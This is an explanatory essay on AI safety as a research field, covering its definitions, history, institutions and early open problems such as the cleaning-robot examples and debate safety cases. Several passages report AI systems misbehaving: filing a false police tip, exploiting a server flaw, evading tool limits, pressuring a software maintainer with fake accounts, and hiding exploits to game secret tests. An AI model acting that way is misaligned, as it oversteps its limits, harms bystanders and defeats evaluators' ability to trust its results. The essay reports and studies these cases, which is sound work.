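# AI safety as a research field across computer science, economics and philosophy

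## What AI safety is and what makes a research field

AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Computer scientists do much of this work by testing the systems and changing their training. Economists study the companies and governments that build and buy the systems, and philosophers ask what the systems ought to do and how bad a failure could be. The harms range from a hiring program that treats applicants unfairly to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about how much of that range the term "AI safety" should cover. They also disagree about whether the people working under that name form one field, several fields, or a cause that includes some research.

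### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The entry falsely indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders on the site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to come up with example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and this was one of those pages. The police didn't know about the entry until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

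So there was almost no practical damage. Two days later Anthropic published a longer account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of misbehavior by Claude: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting at data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. On the public facts, that explanation fits the Philadelphia case rather badly, because Claude was told to perform a task on a page and performed one, and nobody has described an obstacle that it worked around.

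A computer scientist would want to know why the system did it, and whether anything in its training taught it to tell a live police form from a practice exercise. They would also want to know whether it would do the same again on, say, a hospital's website, and whether a test could have caught the behavior beforehand.

An economist would start with the incentives. Anthropic ran the exercise and stood to benefit from it, while any cost would have fallen on detectives and a bereaved family who had no part in it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. They expect people to take too little care in such cases unless liability, regulation or concern for reputation shifts the cost back to whoever caused it.

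A philosopher would ask what Claude should have done. Refusing to fill in any form on a real website would be safe, but it would also make the system useless for tasks like booking a dentist appointment. A philosopher would also ask who is to blame. On most accounts a lie requires an intention to deceive, and it is far from obvious that a language model has intentions, so perhaps the people who set up the exercise are at fault.

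These inquiries depend on one another. An engineer cannot train a model to leave sensitive forms alone until someone has said which forms are sensitive and why. The philosopher's rule is of little use if no training method can instill it, and a method that works will go unused if no company has a reason to pay for it.

Much of this falls under alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), describes alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits it has been given. The institute was explaining an accident during one of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In that case, the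 model clearly overstepped. The Philadelphia case is less clear, because nobody may have thought to write down the limit in question (don't send the police invented leads), and people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has been "given" an unwritten limit.

### From a philosophical worry to government offices

Concern about AI safety predates modern AI systems. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine that learns from experience gains some independence and could defy our wishes. For decades the subject was confined to essays and the occasional book. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects. The panel was generally skeptical of radical scenarios but wanted more research on checking how complex programs behave. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, introduced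 the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that future systems more capable than people could threaten human existence. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared such fears in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

That same year, dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society, and more than 8,000 people have since signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded $6.5 million in research grants. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda, turned some of the worries about AI into questions that machine-learning researchers could study with experiments.

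Governments entered the field in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network.

In 2025, government AI safety institutes began dropping the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on topics such as algorithmic bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. The international network dropped the word in December 2025. Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute only weeks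 earlier, however, so these changes do not amount to a general retreat.

The word "safety" also survives in the title of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chaired the 96 experts who produced the first edition in January 2025, at the request of the 30 countries that had attended the Bletchley summit. They wrote that policymakers risk adopting pointless measures if they act before the evidence is clear, and acting too late if they wait for it. The second and latest full edition appeared on February 3, 2026, ahead of a summit in India, without the support of the United States, which had backed the first.

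Academic institutions took longer to form. In 2021, AI safety still had "no independent conference", according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). Its researchers met at workshops and panels within the big machine-learning conferences, and at talks hosted by a few laboratories. The machine-learning fairness community, which is about the same age, had had its own conference since 2017.

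AI safety now has a new journal and a candidate for the conference it lacked in 2021. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with more than 40 talks on subjects from disinformation to interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally). The speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, both Nobel laureates. Whether this counts as an AI safety conference depends on how one reads the association's name, which gives safety and ethics equal weight.

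### What a field is

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define a field as any recognizably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject matter. They use "discipline" to mean the same thing, but allow that some readers will want to reserve that word for communities with more official standing. The stricter usage is useful here because it distinguishes a discipline like economics, which has its own degrees, departments and journals, from a field, which doesn't need them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety is clearly a field in their loose sense, though their definition might also include many hobbies that involve research.

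Sociologists of higher education tend to be more interested in what academics do than in definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote one of them, Paul Trowler, who holds that disciplines come into being through ordinary practices such as teaching, conferences, departmental meetings, writing together and arguing over money. On this view, the boundary between two disciplines depends mostly on which academics take part in these practices together, so it can move when their habits change, regardless of how anyone defines the disciplines.

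This bears on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, which people often blur. In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one problem side by side, each with its own methods. In interdisciplinary work, researchers combine methods from several disciplines in a single piece of work. Suppose a city commissioned a report on the Philadelphia tip with separate chapters by an engineer, an economist and an ethicist. That report would be multidisciplinary, and each chapter could stand without the other two. Suppose instead that the economist worked out what penalty would make a company stop such tests, using the engineer's figures for how often the model misfires and the ethicist's ranking of which forms matter most. That work would be interdisciplinary, because the economist's answer would depend on the contributions of the other two.

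In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Dean and colleagues call the study of human-robot interaction "multidisciplinary", yet they describe its researchers building models from psychology and the social sciences into the mathematics that controls the robot. By the strict definition, that is a fairly pure example of interdisciplinary work. They also describe how AI researchers, in work that forms part of AI safety's ancestry, borrowed from mechanism design, a part of economics in which the designer first chooses the desired outcome and then works backward to incentives that will lead self-interested participants to produce it. The label "interdisciplinary" on a department or a grant is therefore poor evidence of whether the work meets the strict definition, and one has to look at what the researchers did with each other's methods.

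### Three tests

The definition of a field as a cohesive community inquiring into a subject has three ingredients, and each one suggests something to check.

The first is a shared subject. Members of a field should mostly agree on whether a piece of research belongs to it, even in hard cases. They don't need to agree completely, since biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive. But if half the members would exclude what the other half consider the core, there are probably two fields using one name.

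A research field needs shared problems and agreed ways of judging answers, as well as a common subject. Dean and colleagues compared three young areas of AI research: AI safety, fairness in machine learning, and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", which is the engineering of robots and automated systems that operate around people. All three communities agreed that a good system should be safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision, but they disagreed about what a well-designed system looks like. In AI safety, as Dean and colleagues saw it, the designer had to treat human preferences as uncertain and let the system learn them by observing people. Fairness researchers wanted to translate the standards that institutions already use for deciding who gets what into a well-defined computation. Autonomy researchers asked whether the boundary between human and machine was known and under control.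 An answer that satisfied one group could therefore be of little interest to another, even though all three would say they were trying to make AI good for people.

This second test can reasonably require that people trained in one discipline can tell when a colleague trained in another has succeeded, and that they change their own work as a result. Requiring a single standard would be unfair and would exclude many respectable fields. Computer scientists usually want a repeatable experiment or a proof. Economists accept a model with clear assumptions whose predictions hold up in data, while philosophers look for an argument that withstands the best objections.

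The third test concerns institutions: conferences, journals, degrees, jobs, and reviewers who know the work. Who controls these institutions matters as much as whether they exist. A minister can remove a field's name from a government office, as happened in London, and researchers have no vote. A conference whose members choose its program is a better sign that a community can sustain itself. This test is the easiest of the three to pass with money, since a donor can pay for a journal or a professorship long before anybody has agreed on what a good answer looks like.

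Having a subject, societies and journals doesn't make a field right. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, had all three.

### Why the label matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this dispute is about more than words, because a field's boundaries shape what researchers have to read, who collaborates with whom, how a community sets its standards and which trends it takes seriously. These effects grow stronger as the boundaries become built into journals, funding bodies and departments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include research on bias and privacy, but their argument about the effects of boundaries would apply equally if someone wanted to exclude it.

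The definition of AI safety most plainly affects funding. Canada has set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Officials have to decide which projects that money covers, and an economist who studies competition between AI companies may or may not be eligible depending on how the officials define AI safety. A university that advertises a post in AI safety must likewise decide whether a philosopher can apply and who sits on the hiring committee. The definition also affects peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before publication. An editor who receives a paper on the Philadelphia incident will send it to people the editor considers experts in its field, and three machine-learning engineers would probably reach quite different verdicts from three moral philosophers.

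How the field is defined also affects who advises governments. Ministers and their staff cannot read the whole literature, so they consult people known as experts in the subject. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, researchers who work on algorithmic bias had some reason to expect to be consulted less often.

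## Where the boundary of AI safety is drawn

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the widest definition of AI safety in serious use, which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to the field if and only if it "is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition covers harms of any size and any research method, whether the researcher runs experiments, proves theorems or drafts laws.

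They contrast this with two narrower definitions already in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to large-scale harm from future AI systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to stop aircraft, reactors and other built systems from hurting people. Safety engineers list how a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each harm is, and recommend changes that lower the total risk. On this view, a project counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies such methods to AI.

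To count papers on AI safety, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, defined the field as primarily technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended behavior in AI systems. This definition leaves out legal, political and social research. CSET then searched for work on robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be rather than being given a fixed one. CSET acknowledged that the boundary was imprecise and called the term a "fuzzy catch-all".

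In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), computer scientist Andrew Critch argued for using several terms instead of one. Critch uses "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, so the term covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligence. "AI existential safety" is the special case of preventing AI from posing risks as morally grave as human extinction. Critch treats alignment as a separate goal, and also distinguishes ethics (which principles developers and systems should follow) from governance (identifying and enforcing norms).

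Critch worried most about the gap between alignment and existential safety. Alignment research usually concerns one person and one AI system, but a society will contain many of both, and systems that each obey their owner could still do terrible damage collectively. The same essay gives an example in which AI systems carry out an operation a million times, each time with a tiny chance of wiping out humanity. To be even 55% sure of surviving all million, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of surviving each one (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). A carmaker can recall its cars after the first bad crash, but no one would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

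People have also chosen terms for tactical reasons. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, written by a founding research director at Britain's AI institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and describes it as an effort to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that people worried about extinction later popularized "existential safety" to counter the dilution of the earlier term. The essay also quotes a researcher who had recently said they just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that they might have said the opposite five years earlier.

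### What researchers say and how they apply the word

The argument for the broad definition starts from a distinction that Harding and Kirk-Giannini take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are using when they apply a word, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they apply it. Suppose a library has a sign forbidding conversation in the reading room, but the staff only scold people talking on the phone. If the staff believe they are enforcing the sign, their manifest concept of forbidden noise is conversation and their operative concept is phone calls.

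Researchers often seem to use the broad definition of AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, and Wikipedia's article on AI safety refers to "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". But the Wikipedia article also says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Similarly, a 2021 agenda by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A 2022 guide by the researcher Sam Bowman uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as people in all areas.

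Encyclopedia articles and research agendas are weaker evidence of an operative concept than they seem, because they show only what people say about AI safety. Decisions about which papers a safety workshop rejects, or whom a safety team won't hire, would show how researchers apply the term, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini report few such decisions.

AI companies' own rules provide better evidence. The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, and most have no threshold that a racially biased model would cross. (Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.) A company that commits to act on one risk and doesn't mention another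 gives a fairly clear sign of what it means by "safety".

Published research has a different focus. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, with a definition of safety taken from the frameworks, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 of them were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming and deception, or control (containing a model that may be working against its operators). Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72%. The classification used only titles and abstracts, so some of the interpretability researchers may well have had catastrophe in mind. Even so, the Catastrophic Conception seems to govern what companies have promised to act on much more than what researchers work on.

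### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini turn to conceptual engineering, a method in philosophy that asks which concept would be best to have, to decide how people should use the term "AI safety". Showing that people use it inconsistently doesn't settle that question. They want a definition that explains why the projects everyone already recognizes as AI safety belong together, and that helps reduce the harm AI systems cause.

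Philosophers ask whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to seek power. Engineers work on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs that a system wasn't built to handle. Their methods have almost nothing in common, but both groups are trying to prevent harm from AI, which explains why their work belongs to one field. The Catastrophic Conception is worse at uniting the field, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to small harms as readily as to large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what its training text contains, and researchers who studied only the bomb instructions would miss the connection. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosophers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any narrower definition risks separating related work, while any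 wider one would include unrelated projects.

That conclusion is rather hasty, because a shared aim unites people only loosely. Vets, fence builders and moral philosophers may all want to reduce the suffering of farm animals, but it would be odd to call them a field if they had never read each other's work. The two philosophers might well accept this. They want researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms to start publishing in the same places, and they want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, so the broad definition partly describes a field they hope to see rather than the one that exists.

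One way to draw the boundary of AI safety is to compare how well three imagined research communities would reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and governments choose expert advisers by the same standard. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only the prevention of future catastrophes counts toward a project's rank. In the Engineering Scenario, a project must use engineering methods to be considered. The Safe Scenario prevents the most harm in this comparison, because the other two communities pass over some work that would have prevented harm.

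The Safe Scenario could hardly have lost the comparison, because it is described as a community that ranks projects well. No definition can bring that about. A definition only settles which projects are in the field, and people in a broad field could still rank them by fashion or lobbying. A narrow field doesn't have to hurt the work it leaves out either, provided another field picks up that work and has its own money. For example, cardiologists don't set broken legs, but this doesn't harm patients because other doctors do.

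So the argument also needs the premise that money and influence go to work labelled "AI safety" and that work without the label gets too little of either. This is an empirical claim, plausible where a government has a budget line for "safety" and less plausible for a university department that can hire whomever it likes.

### Is the broad definition too broad?

This definition is wide, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini list kinds of work it excludes. They don't think legitimacy reduces to harm, so the definition leaves out work on whether anyone has the right to wield the power that AI gives them. Work on explaining a decision to the person it went against, so that they can understand and perhaps challenge it, need not aim at preventing future harm. The same is true of work on justice for people whom an AI system has already hurt, and of work on using AI to invent better forms of political representation.

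They add in a footnote that research questioning whether an outcome is harmful, or whether it can be measured, often falls outside the field too. An audit that measures a hiring model's bias would then be AI safety, while a philosopher's argument that the audit measures the wrong thing might not be, even though the audit's value depends on how well that argument can be answered.

People who fear extinction object instead that a broad field will neglect the worst risks. The reply is that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that ranks by harm prevented will still put it first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect it won't turn out that way, though they offer little support for this. They also remark that technical work is much easier to do and to assess when the systems actually exist. Their opponents can use this point,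 because if reviewers can judge a bias audit in an afternoon but can barely judge a theory about systems nobody has built, ranking by demonstrated merit will favor the audit, whatever the theory is worth. This difficulty is the best argument for a protected area of catastrophic-risk research, and it doesn't require anyone to claim that bias is unimportant.

Safety engineers also object to how broadly "safety" is used in AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a standard engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It then applies the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" referred to repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children, and it now includes shunning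 a colleague at the office. "Safety" in AI has likewise expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as low mood after too much time with a chatbot.

By this measure, algorithmic bias and existential risk are both recent additions, which counts against the view that one is the original subject and the other an intruder. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether broadening the term is good or bad overall. They report the journalist Reed Albergotti's comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody would also put that agency in charge of discrimination and of finding new work for people who lose their jobs, but some proposals for AI safety are about that broad. A defender of the broad definition can reply that it sets the membership of a research field, not the duties of an agency, and that the field's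 members can divide the work among themselves.

The Engineering Conception is also easier to defend than its critics allow. Safety engineers have long studied the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine itself, so licensing rules for AI wouldn't be foreign to them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) even combines an inclusive conception of the field with the view that it extends existing engineering practice. The hard case for engineers is harm from autonomous systems that pursue their own goals, which has no real precedent in engineering.

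### Four projects

The definitions differ most visibly when they are applied to particular pieces of work. Examples include a bias audit that checks a hiring model for racial discrimination, a robustness study that tests aircraft software with a machine-learning component, an interpretability paper about a large language model written only out of curiosity, and an economic model of a race between AI developers in which each cuts corners for fear of coming second.

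| Project | Any harm from AI | Catastrophic risk | Safety engineering | Unintended behavior | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of a hiring model | In | Out | In, if it uses risk analysis | In, if technical | Safety or ethics |
| Robustness study for aircraft software | In | Out | In | In | Safety |
| Interpretability paper from curiosity | Out | Out | Doubtful | Out by aim, in by topic | None, going by aim |
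| Economist's model of an AI race | In, if meant to reduce harm | In, if catastrophe is the worry | Out | Out | Governance, or existential safety if the stake is extinction |

The aircraft study fits the definitions of AI safety best, and only the Catastrophic Conception excludes it completely. Yet when Critch scored research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, robustness to changing conditions got 1 out of 10, against 6 for fairness and 8 for interpretability. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and they date from 2020. Critch reasoned that companies will pay for robust products anyway. Fairness research, in contrast, shows that engineers can deliver what the public demands of AI, which makes it harder for companies to dismiss the next demand as impossible. A bias audit could therefore help prevent a catastrophe even if its author never considered that risk.

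The interpretability paper doesn't meet CSET's definition by unintended behavior, which requires an aim, but it would still be counted under CSET's method. CSET found papers by grouping them according to citations, and a paper on interpretability will be grouped with others on the subject whatever its author intended. Silva's scheme gives the oddest result, because it would put the audit under ethics and the aircraft study in a separate class for reliability, leaving the curiosity-driven interpretability paper as perhaps the most likely of the four to count as safety.

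### Membership by intention

The curiosity-driven paper falls outside the broad definition only because its author didn't intend to prevent harm. If a colleague ran the same experiments, got the same results, and wrote them up as a step toward catching deceptive models, that second paper would meet the definition.

This looks like a flaw, for a reason Harding and Kirk-Giannini give when they argue against the Catastrophic Conception. They point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one frames its contribution in terms of future systems. In practice, the researchers who use that framing will be those who already accept the catastrophic view, so they become the field's gatekeepers. The same objection applies to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition if "harm" replaces "future systems". By Silva's count, 37% of safety abstracts are not framed in terms of any harm.

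It is reasonable to define a field as a whole by its aim. Cancer research, for example, aims to understand and treat cancer. It includes a trial of a drug that turns out to be useless, but not a biologist's study of yeast for its own sake, even if oncologists later find the results indispensable. If a field were defined by its effects instead, nobody would know which work belonged to it until years later, and some well-meant work would be excluded. *What just happened?* argues that no widespread definition of "alignment research", let alone "AI safety", now makes it "robustly good for the world". Someone can accept that and still define AI safety by its aim, as long as they don't assume that work in the field has good results.

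Defining AI safety by researchers' intentions causes problems when officials use the definition to judge individual papers or grant applications, because they can't see intentions and applicants soon learn what to write. For these decisions, it makes more sense to ask which harm a result could help prevent, and how, because a reviewer can check the answer against the work itself. Researchers motivated by curiosity could then get funding without pretending that safety is their motive.

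### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting intentional attacks on an AI system, which would place deliberate attacks outside AI safety. They illustrate the difference with a message that needs one precaution against noise on the line and another against deliberate tampering. To detect noise, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, noise has probably garbled the text. An attacker can defeat this check by altering the message and computing a new checksum to match, so the sender has to compute the number with a secret key that only the two correspondents share.

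This is a good reason to distinguish accidents from attacks when choosing tools, but the distinction is harder to maintain as a boundary between fields. CSET counts defense against deliberate attacks as robustness research, and therefore as safety. The International AI Safety Report also covers malicious use. The distinction also depends heavily on whose intentions count. Someone who tricks a chatbot past its filters has attacked it, but someone who simply asks for help making a poison and gets it has not, even though the user intends the harm and the developer doesn't. In the British institute's accident of July 2026, no human carried out an attack, but the maintainer who received malicious code from Mythos 5 could fairly have called it one.

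Lin and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a hijacked car can crash, so a security failure can become a safety failure, and they recommend managing both kinds of risk together. Their best reply is that mixed cases need both sets of tools, and that people choose tools better when they know which problem each one solves.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) instead distinguishes safety from security by who decides what counts as a failure. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable, with society's current values determining what is tolerable. Safety in this sense is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it and the ways they'll predictably misuse it. Security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written. For example, a locked cabinet keeps a gun secure, but a society where people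 don't shoot each other owes its safety more to laws, training and norms than to locked cabinets.

By this standard, Singhal argues, frontier safety frameworks mostly provide security, since the developer writes the thresholds and also judges whether the model has stayed within them. The two proposals therefore disagree about a central case. A model that escapes its developer's control with no human attacker involved is a safety problem for Lin and colleagues, while for Singhal the safeguards against it are security measures. (There is even a third usage: *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI security as a related field that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems.)

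A developer could reply that somebody has to set the first thresholds because society hasn't yet said how much risk from AI it will tolerate. Singhal grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can make people safer, but objects to a company treating its own threshold as proof that the remaining risk is acceptable to everyone else.

### The case against a separate field

*A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* argues that AI safety shouldn't be a separate field. It should merge with research on building general AI, and technical work shouldn't be separated from social, legal and political work. An AI system, however intelligent, is a physical thing with limits on its energy, memory and communication speed. Existing sciences, from control theory to neuroscience, therefore apply to it, and safety researchers needn't invent new theories of intelligence in relative isolation.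 On this view, developers and safety researchers should together design the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. The paper's guess is that fewer than ten people active in AI safety deeply understand current theories in most of the relevant disciplines, so it favors teams whose members each know a few of them deeply.

*Don't just aim for frontier labs* makes a more practical version of the argument. The writer, who has 15 years of experience in cybersecurity, observes that security specialists work throughout the economy rather than clustering in the companies that make the underlying tools. If AI safety followed that pattern, a hospital or bank that used AI would employ people who knew how the AI could go wrong.

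The best reply is that if safety research dissolved into AI research, work that no product depends on, such as studying how thousands of separately owned AI systems might interact, would have to compete with work that earns money. Robustness would survive very well. Critch notes that it has never been neglected much, because companies can't sell products that keep failing. Critch also points out that most AI researchers already saw their work as a step toward safe and useful applications, but many of them came to feel that they hadn't looked far enough ahead.

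The case for merging AI safety with the rest of AI development is stronger for training than for funding. Every engineer who builds AI systems could learn to look for hazards, as a chemist learns to handle solvents, and this would probably make the systems better. But a company whose engineers all know about safety is still under pressure to release products on schedule, so it helps if some of the people studying what could go wrong are paid by someone else.

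## How computer scientists identify open problems

An open problem is an unanswered question stated precisely enough that researchers would recognize an answer. "Could a powerful AI system turn against its makers?" is too vague, because people wouldn't agree on what would settle it. Computer scientists have three main ways to turn a worry like that into a problem they can work on. They can restate it as a machine learning task. They can write out an argument that a system would be safe and look for the steps they can't support. Or they can start from something a model has done and try to find out why.

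### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to identify problems that were ready for experiments right away. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that such scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation and were not needed to discuss accidents productively.

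Amodei and colleagues identified five problems by asking where faults can enter while someone is building a learning system. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. The designer may reward the wrong objective, or may be able to recognize good behavior only through checks that take too many resources to run often. Even if the objective is right, the system may learn badly, either from poor data or through dangerous experiments of its own. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

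| Where the fault enters | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective leaves something out | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| The objective has a loophole | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Checking the objective is expensive | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray cellphone with the candy wrappers |
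| Learning involves trial and error | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The real setting differs from training | Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Restating a worry this way is harder than the table suggests. In the case of side effects, a designer who rewards a robot for moving a box across a room can subtract points for breaking a vase in its path, but can't list everything the robot shouldn't break. The general problem is therefore to penalize "change to the environment", which requires a formula for measuring that change.

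The obvious formula measures the distance between the room as it is now and the room as it was at the start. A robot that tried to keep this distance small would also try to stop everyone else from moving things. A better formula compares the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had done nothing:

reward = points for the task − λ × distance(actual room, room if the robot had stayed passive)

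The number λ sets how much side effects count. But staying passive can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature or as something that is always changing.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot's influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is roughly how much information the robot's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not. But if a bystander writes down everything the robot does, the robot has the maximum influence. A penalty on influence could also lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option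 of smashing it later. None of these formulas works, but each has a flaw that other researchers can try to fix, and a student can test the fix in a simulated room.

Other researchers soon took up the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) recast several of the problems as tiny simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms collected the visible reward quite well but failed wherever it left out something the designer wanted, as expected, since nothing in either algorithm dealt with the difference. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied the same five problems to programs that improve by mutation and selection. Side effects had often been impossible in that work only because the simulated robots had nothing of value to break. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported some progress through inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as an incomplete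 description of what the designer wants. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and systemic effects to the subject, but the cleaning robot was still the standard illustration when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* appeared in 2024.

Nobody has solved any of the five problems in general. Reward hacking, whose theory a later section covers, is now common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the evaluation group METR ran before the model's release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a secret set of tests, and METR recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model in that test setup. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was arguably a negative side effect, since the task didn't account for the harm a made-up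 lead does to other people. Safe exploration looks easier for a language model that practices in a sealed-off computer than for a cleaning robot, but the Philadelphia form was on a live website.

### Gaps in an argument for honest AI

The alignment team at UK AISI set out a more systematic method in 2025. It uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The team takes a promising proposal for aligning AI, sketches the safety case a developer would need if the proposal worked, and marks the gaps in the argument. It then tries to phrase each gap as a problem in an existing specialty and to find specialists who don't yet work on alignment.

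Its main example is debate, a proposal for training AI systems to be honest even about questions that people can't check for themselves. One system defends an answer, another challenges it, and people settle some of the smaller points in dispute. The designers try to set up the rules so that giving honest, accurate answers is the way to win. A developer who had trained a system like this would have to defend four claims:

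1. Training really has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the systems play it well enough.
3. The system will go on behaving in much the same way after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Exploration hacking is a problem for the claim that the systems have learned to play well. A system trained by reinforcement can only learn from moves it tries. If it avoids certain moves, such as ones that would expose its own errors, training can't strengthen them, and the game seems to the developer to have settled down. The institute's mathematical arguments are about equilibria, where neither player could do better by changing strategy, so someone has to show that finished training has reached one.

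Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, offers such guarantees only for convex problems. A convex problem is like a valley with a single lowest point, so walking downhill always gets you there. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the team hopes that newer theories closer to real networks will help. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers freeze one debater and train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater probably wasn't holding back.

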